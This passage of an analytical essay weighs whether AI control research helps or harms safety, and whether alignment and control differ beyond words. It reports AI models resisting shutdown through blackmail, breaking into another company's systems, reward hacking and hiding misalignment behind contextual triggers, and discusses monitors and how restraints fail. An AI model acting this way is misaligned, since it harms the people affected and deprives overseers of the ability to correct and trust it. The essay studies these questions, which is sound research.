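How researchers are spread between labs matters too. In the same discussion, Xu suggested that too many safety researchers might have gone to Anthropic and too few to Google DeepMind. Restraints on Anthropic's agents don't restrain Google's, so the field could reach an ideal ratio overall while one company had hardly anyone working on either alignment or containment. Arb Research's estimates suggest this is a real possibility. It compared five large AI companies and put safety teams at under 5% of staff in the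 best case and under 1% in the worst.

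## Whether work on restraints does harm

Xu, Shlegeris and Harris disagree about how many people should work on control, but all three think some people should. A few critics make arguments that, if correct, mean nobody should. If one more control researcher makes a catastrophe more likely, the marginal return is negative no matter how neglected the field is.

### Making misaligned systems usable

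Wei Dai made one such argument in the replies to *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Better restraints make it practical to use AIs whose motives nobody trusts.
2. Companies earn more from these AIs, so they deploy them sooner and race harder.
3. A pause becomes more expensive and harder to arrange.
4. Labs use restrained AIs to restrain stronger ones until the restraints fail.

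In a related complaint, Habryka wrote that people who start thinking about control mostly seem to come up with more commercial uses for AI, which he expected to make matters worse.

The second step looks weakest, because it assumes that companies are waiting for better restraints, and mostly they haven't been. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run capable agents behind restraints that were modest or had serious gaps. Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos-class models is a counterexample, since it would presumably have released them earlier if it had finished the cybersecurity safeguards sooner. But those safeguards protect against misuse by people, which most control researchers don't work on.

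Replying to Dai, Greenblatt said the extra control research he wanted had little economic value. He thought that if everyone who might do control research worked on capabilities instead, they might speed up AI by perhaps 5%, and that their control work would speed it up far less. He accepted that labs might use control as an excuse to keep scaling, but expected them to find another excuse without it. He thought this worry was a reason to favour research on testing restraints over developing new ones, since a good test makes it easier to show that a lab is being unreasonable. He could also imagine Dai being right if AIs schemed so openly that nobody could get useful work out of them without restraints.

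The third step matters most to anyone who hopes for a halt. Suppose that a lasting pause would remove the risk entirely and has a chance *p* of happening. Control work cuts the risk without a pause by a share *r*, but lowers the chance of a pause by *d*. It then does more harm than good when:

d > (1 − p) × r / (1 − r)

If a pause has a 10% chance and control work cuts the remaining risk by 10%, control work would have to eliminate the chance of a pause entirely to cancel out its own benefit. If it cuts the risk by only 1%, lowering the chance of a pause by 0.9 percentage points is enough. The argument is therefore strongest for people who, like MIRI, think restraints do almost nothing about superintelligence. Nobody has measured *d*, the amount by which control work lowers the chance of a pause, and it could be negative. Greenblatt thought a pause just before the most dangerous systems would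 be harder to coordinate than one today, but that the case for it might be far easier to make.

### Losing a warning

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, worries about what happens when restraints work. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), which he presents as mostly a guess, he argues that control matters little if alignment is going well. If alignment is going badly, he expects this:

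1. A misaligned AI that is too weak to take over tries something harmful.
2. Without restraints, it does visible damage before the rest of society stops it.
3. The damage frightens governments and the public into serious action.
4. With restraints, the lab stops the attempt privately and reports that its safety systems worked as designed.
5. Nobody outside reacts, and a later, stronger AI gets through.

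He compares control to a dam that holds back one-, five- and ten-year floods but not the fifty-year flood. People feel safe and build by the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. He does not object to all confinement, and thinks methods with a firmer theoretical basis have a better chance of working on stronger systems.

A defender of control replied that looking for misbehaviour should produce more evidence of misalignment. An AI with a sensible plan for gaining power would probably sabotage research or set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company. The public would never see either, and without restraints quite possibly nobody would. Of sabotage, unauthorised copies and escape, the defender thought only escape might cause a much bigger reaction if people caught it late. The defender also thought AIs would rarely kill people or do other obvious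 damage until they had a plausible chance of winning.

Kulveit answered that it matters who has the evidence. He didn't expect a company to shut down if it caught its model sabotaging its work. He argued that aviation became safe because fatal crashes forced states to act on problems that people in the industry already knew about. He also expected AIs to make mistakes when they tried to hide, which would produce accidents ranging fairly smoothly from small to large.

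Events in the summer of 2026 tested this argument and supported the part about private incidents. An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that the Hugging Face break-in felt like a big warning shot to people outside the company, but that related incidents had been happening inside it for a while. Anthropic had a similar incident with an internal deployment of Mythos, which it discovered when the model emailed a researcher who was at lunch. California and New York require companies to disclose safety incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose even the break-in.

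The dates also support Kulveit's argument. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. According to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, and named its own models as the cause two days later. The public heard about the attack before OpenAI noticed it because the victim was another company. If OpenAI's restraints had held, Hugging Face would have had no attack to announce.

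The warning gives less support to the third step, that visible damage leads to serious action. Representative Greg Casar immediately called for compulsory independent testing, compulsory incident disclosure and international cooperation, according to iDNES.cz's *AI se při bezpečnostním testu vymkla kontrole*. OpenAI promised stronger restraints and more work on alignment. In September the White House announced an accord under which companies will adopt internal controls, run stress tests and hire outside evaluators. HotHardware's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* describes it as non-binding. The accord had other causes too, and a political response can take longer than two months. But so far, the best-known warning shot has mostly led to more containment, which Kulveit fears will hide the next one.

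His argument also depends on incidents being serious enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive. Greenblatt asked Dai how anyone could know in advance whether an unrestrained AI would produce a scary warning or a takeover. One of Kulveit's critics pointed out that anyone who wants AIs to cause alarming but survivable trouble should consider releasing the first human-level systems for anyone to download, since that would cause a lot of it. Another thought it seemed "naïvely evil" to knowingly let the world suffer a medium-sized catastrophe. Kulveit said he wasn't advocating creating warning shots, but his critic replied that he was still advocating not averting them.

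The fourth step is easier to fix than the others, since a law could require labs to publish what their restraints catch. The sponsor of New York's law says the version the legislature first passed would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and blames lobbying for the later change. Someone who accepts Kulveit's account of labs' incentives could fund work on disclosure rules instead of opposing control. That would keep more of the warning and avoid the damage, though a report of a failed attempt will probably never alarm people as much as a successful attempt would.

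### Teaching models to be adversaries

Some participants in the debate over control worry about a feedback loop in which labs treat their models as untrusted adversaries, accounts of this enter the next generation's training data, and those models learn that AI assistants plot against their developers. A model that has learned this role may act it out when it gets the chance.

Researchers have tested parts of this loop. In the most direct experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained language models from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For two of the models, about 1% of the text was made-up documents about AIs behaving badly or well in high-stakes situations. Tice and colleagues then gave each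 model thousands of scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

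So text about AI changes how a model predicts an AI will behave. But adding five billion tokens of bad examples raised misaligned choices by only six points, and not at all in unfamiliar scenarios. After the usual further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model trained on the extra bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. In other versions, which were given the bad examples only late in their initial training, the harm persisted after the further training. The models were also too weak for realistic tasks, so the results measure a tendency to pick the wrong answer rather than an ability to do harm.

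Anthropic has looked for the same effect in its own models. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer in up to 96% of runs to avoid being shut down. Anthropic later wrote on X that the original source of this behavior was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation (Euronews, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), the supporting research, found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had dropped its trained character and fallen back on what it had read about AIs in general. Training an experimental model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate tests, similar improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

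These experiments show that better text helps, but they don't quite show that the old text caused the harm. Tice and colleagues came closer to showing that by removing the old text, though on a much smaller model. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, training on text that described reward hacking made models do more of it, even when the text contained only general statements such as "Claude often reward hacks". *Consider keeping your threat models private* reports that later training could reduce the effect.

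The adversarial-role argument is weakest for text about restraints, which none of this work tested. Control research is a tiny part of models' training data. If the 22 papers and posts that Arb Research counted for 2025 averaged 20,000 tokens each, they came to 440,000 tokens, about one eleven-thousandth of what Tice and colleagues added to get their six-point change. Even if copies and commentary multiplied that by a hundred, it would be less than 1% of what they added. News about agents breaking into Hugging Face is probably a much larger source of text about AIs as adversaries, and better restraints would have prevented it.

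The role would also have to survive the rest of training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about dispatchers who chose ships for trading runs, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. They then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. A model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it in 90% of test cases where the motives conflicted. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. The reverse experiment also weakened the profit motive, from 92% to 46%. If a few examples can override a motive learned from documents, a lab could probably override an adversarial role in the same way, at least in situations covered by the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues think models fall back on what they learned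 from documents where safety training has gaps, so the role would matter most in unusual situations, which may include the ones that control researchers worry about.

Defenders of control add that labs can reduce this risk with little effort by telling a model why they take precautions, and that they would take them with any system whose motives they can't verify. Results from Anthropic offer some indirect support. Training a model on examples of refusing to misbehave cut its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%, whereas examples that also explained the reasons cut it to 3%. Those reasons concerned ethical dilemmas rather than restraints, and a model might still resent a precaution it understood. But explaining takes so little work that even a small benefit would justify it.

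Labs could also keep some writing out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at Geodesic Research and Redwood Research removed text about ways to subvert oversight and defences against them, and their models lost much of that knowledge while keeping general knowledge of machine learning. Such filtering mainly addresses what a model knows rather than the role it plays. Removing all discussion of AI would make a model worse at alignment research and at advising governments, because it would know little about AI risk. For that reason, a researcher on the *Alignment Pretraining* study said in its LessWrong discussion that they did not expect to recommend removing all of it.

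### The same charges against alignment

The deployment argument also applies to alignment work, probably more than to control, because customers pay for well-behaved models. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, whether or not the system goes out of control. If he is right, making a system obedient doesn't remove the danger and may bring it about sooner.

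Alignment work can also hide warning signs. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Conversation with a model can also badly mislead a tester. Baines and colleagues trained one model that followed its charter 90% of the time and another that followed it 13% of the time, and both endorsed the charter about equally when asked.

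Three other common fixes may also conceal misalignment rather than remove it: diluting bad training data with good data, corrective training, and prompts that give an innocent explanation for bad behaviour. The researcher Owain Evans tested all three, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with him. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Jan Dubiński, Evans and colleagues, describes the remaining misalignment as hidden behind contextual triggers, so it appears only in particular circumstances. A tester who doesn't reproduce those circumstances will see a well-behaved model.

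Kulveit anticipated the comparison and replied that some kinds of alignment research carry over to stronger systems better than others. This is a fair defence of the kinds that carry over well, but control researchers can defend methods for testing restraints in the same way. False assurance about a model's motives may also be more dangerous than false assurance about its restraints, because a lab that trusts its model has a reason to relax the restraints. Anyone who would stop funding control because it speeds deployment or hides warnings should, to be consistent, also stop funding much of the alignment work at the labs. That would leave mainly foundational theory and the campaign for a halt, which is close to MIRI's current position.

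## How much of the disagreement is about words

If the same objections apply to both alignment and containment, the two may be less distinct than the people arguing over them suggest, and some of the argument may be about how to use the words. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes testing for this by banning the contested word and checking whether the two sides can still state something they disagree about. If they can't, the dispute was almost certainly about the word.

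Chalmers takes his first example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "goes round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once everyone says which they mean, they have nothing left to argue about. Two people arguing over free will, by contrast, may stop using the phrase and still disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible for anything.

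Many disputes are partly verbal, and the same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between two people and a real one between two others. People can also appear to agree because they accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. The test therefore has to compare MIRI, Redwood Research and the labs two at a time.

### Whether anyone can sort the research

In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Mark Xu defined alignment as ensuring that AIs do what you want, and control as ensuring that if they don't, you are still OK and can use them for productive work. Rohin Shah objected that this makes control look like part of alignment, since a restrained AI that does useful work and no harm is doing roughly what you want. He thought alignment had to mean either that a model does what you want whatever its surroundings, or that it tries to do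 what you want.

Even people sympathetic to control define it differently. Filan (2024), in *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, describes it as ensuring that AI systems couldn't take over the world even if they were trying to. A lab that switched its AI off would meet this definition but not Xu's, because it would get no work from the AI.

Shah confidently placed a few projects, putting the theory of debate under alignment and cutting a model's internet access under control. His list of projects that could go under either was longer, and included interpretability, capability tests, AI critics and work on keeping a model's stated reasoning honest. Ryan Greenblatt also saw little use in sorting research this way. He wanted to separate two reasons for thinking you are safe: the AI wouldn't do anything bad, or it couldn't without getting caught.

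Some of Shah's disagreement with Xu didn't depend on the labels. Shah noted that work labeled control is unusually concrete about the threats it considers and tries to give assurance in the worst case. If Xu was asking for more of that, the two probably also disagreed about how much safety research should plan for the worst case.

The proposed ratios have a similar problem. A commenter on *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* distinguished a broad notion of control from a narrower "black-box" one, which doesn't rely on looking inside the model, and thought the 50/50 split followed from the broad notion. Greenblatt's own guess, about 20% of all safety work and perhaps 30% of the labs', covered only the black-box kind. If each sense had its own name, as Chalmers recommends, somebody could accept both figures without contradiction.

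### Three projects that fit under both headings

Suppose a team learns to read a model's internal states. The project counts as alignment if the team uses the readings to find out what motives training produced and then changes the training, and as containment if it uses them to raise an alarm while the model is working. Greenblatt wants tests of restraints to include such alarms, provided someone has separately established how reliable they are. The team may not know for years which use will matter more.

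Another team builds deliberately misaligned test models. Researchers can use them to study which kinds of training produce bad motives and whether further training removes them, which is alignment research. A lab can also use them in place of a scheming AI when it tests its restraints. One person who replied to Xu counted them under a broad notion of control, alongside frightening demonstrations. In the same discussion, Greenblatt suggested experimenting on huge numbers of them as part of making AIs trustworthy enough to take over decisions, which is an alignment goal.

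A third team trains AIs to help people judge other AIs' work. This is alignment work when the judgements are used in training, because better judgements mean that the model gets rewarded for the right things. The same AIs can also review a trained agent's work before anybody relies on it, which is containment. Greenblatt thought researchers in this area should be about equally excited about both uses.

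Choices about what to count as alignment or containment can reverse a published ratio. The 2026 count of conference papers gave 2.4 alignment papers for each containment paper. That ratio depends on leaving out 657 interpretability papers and counting 164 papers on scalable oversight, the third team's field, as alignment.

| Interpretability counts as | Scalable oversight counts as | Alignment papers | Containment papers | Ratio |
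|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Alignment | 621 | 261 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Alignment | Alignment | 1,278 | 261 | 4.9 to 1 |
| Alignment | Containment | 1,114 | 425 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Containment | Alignment | 621 | 918 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Containment | Containment | 457 | 1,082 | 1 to 2.4 |

The dataset has no separate category for misaligned test models, but headcounts are just as sensitive to how that work is classified. If 20 of the 180 alignment researchers in Harris's estimate build such models, counting them under control would change his ratio from 4.5:1 to 2.7:1. Reclassification alone would then shift the ratio further than the commenter who favoured 3:1 wanted.

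A funder would do better to ask which of Greenblatt's two reasons a project would strengthen, and to let one project count towards both. The shares would then add up to more than 100%, but the funder could see which reason had little research behind it.

The labels still matter in some settings. Chalmers points out that a question about words can have serious consequences when the answer determines whether somebody has broken a law or kept a promise. For example, whether a lab kept a promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on "alignment" could depend on whether the computing power used to run its monitors counted as alignment.

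Words also carry associations. In *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, Greenblatt explains that Redwood chose the word "control" partly because it suggests that people must stay vigilant. He feared that lab staff might mistake a restrained model for an aligned one and relax.

### What remains without the words

Without either word, the parties can still disagree about four decisions.

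| Decision | MIRI | Redwood Research | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep building | No, governments should halt development | Restrict scaling now if possible; otherwise hold off on superintelligence while weaker AI is enough | Yes, but more slowly |
| Where the best people should go | Governance and persuading the public | Restraints, once dangerous AI is about a year away | No public ranking of teams |
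| Whether to use a system known to be misaligned | Not if it could win a fight with humanity | Yes, if its restraints survive determined attacks | Yes, at least when the known flaws seem mild |
| What evidence permits deployment | For superintelligence, a scientific consensus that it won't destroy humanity | Skilled people trying and failing to beat the restraints | The company's overall judgement, sometimes with outside review |

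#### MIRI and Redwood

MIRI and Redwood come closest to agreeing on whether to keep building AI. On that question, they differ mainly about whether a halt is achievable and what to do without one.

Their disagreement became clearer when a critic from the control camp complained that the statement by Bensinger and colleagues left out the years in which AI might be roughly as capable as people. A defender of the statement agreed that control research was important and was more likely to succeed if progress was gradual. Part of the exchange was about presentation, since the critic wanted the statement to mention those years even if they didn't change its recommendations.

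The rest was about how much those years would help. The critic thought that three years with near-human AI would make a takeover look about a third as likely. A defender of MIRI's view compared developing AI to raising a dragon in a city. The owner can learn from the dragon safely only while it is too small to burn the city down, and slower growth doesn't remove the leap to one that is big enough. The critic replied that AIs might start plotting long before they could win, which would leave time to try out remedies.

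MIRI and Redwood could have had this argument without the words "alignment" or "control". They disagree about where the best people should go, whether to use a misaligned system and what evidence would be good enough. One participant on MIRI's side thought the crux was whether it is more valuable to improve the odds during such a period or to steer towards a pause.

#### Redwood and the labs

Redwood and the labs no longer disagree much about whether to use control measures. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting that Redwood co-hosted in April, describes frontier labs as putting these measures into practice.

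They also broadly agree that a lab may use a system with known faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, improved both the model's training and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. Redwood wants to make it possible to use even a scheming AI, though Greenblatt would want some kind of deal that secured the AI's consent, because he thinks it "decently evil" to use an AI that really doesn't want to work for you.

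The clearest disagreement beyond wording is about evidence. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. This is a sensible check on known failures, but Redwood's standard also requires people to look for failures nobody has seen yet.

Anthropic's first attempt at a full safety argument took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the usual approach of arguing from a model's limited capability, its alignment or its restraints proved inadequate for today's models. An internal Anthropic team and METR reviewed the argument, and both accepted its estimate of the risk but doubted parts of the reasoning and evidence. Redwood doesn't want safety to depend that heavily on overall judgement. Greenblatt hoped for safety arguments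 that third parties would enforce.

When Redwood and a lab both say they favour control, they may mean partly different things. Redwood means restraints that would hold even if the model were trying to beat them, whereas Google DeepMind's system has so far mostly caught honest mistakes. The labs don't publish how they assign their best people, so outsiders can't tell whether they and Redwood also disagree about where those people should go. They do disagree about whether to keep building, since Greenblatt would go further than the slowdown that lab leaders have endorsed.

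#### MIRI and the labs

MIRI and the labs use "alignment" for different things. When Anthropic calls a model its best aligned so far, it is judging how a current system behaves. Bensinger and colleagues define the alignment of superintelligence as robustly directing it at the goals its developers intend. They believe nobody is close to doing this, and that an AI can act docile when it is convenient without being docile. Anthropic's model could therefore be better aligned than the last one even if MIRI is right that aligning superintelligence is nowhere near solved.

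But they still disagree on all four decisions. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow capability improvements so that safety work can keep up, and expects progress to seem fast even then.

People who want different things can now agree on the word "pacing". The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all backed a slower pace, and that OpenAI had paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. MIRI could support that request, since its governance team already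 studies how to verify what AI chips are doing. But MIRI wants to use those tools to stop development, while the lab leaders want to slow it.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so evidence could in principle settle part of his disagreement with MIRI. His other reasons for opposing a pause are that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great. An enforceable agreement that included China would largely answer the first concern, but people would still have to wait for the benefits.

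Lifland takes a position between the two. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China would allow without a deal. Someone who accepted that argument would disagree with Amodei about whether to keep building, even if they didn't share MIRI's 90% estimate.
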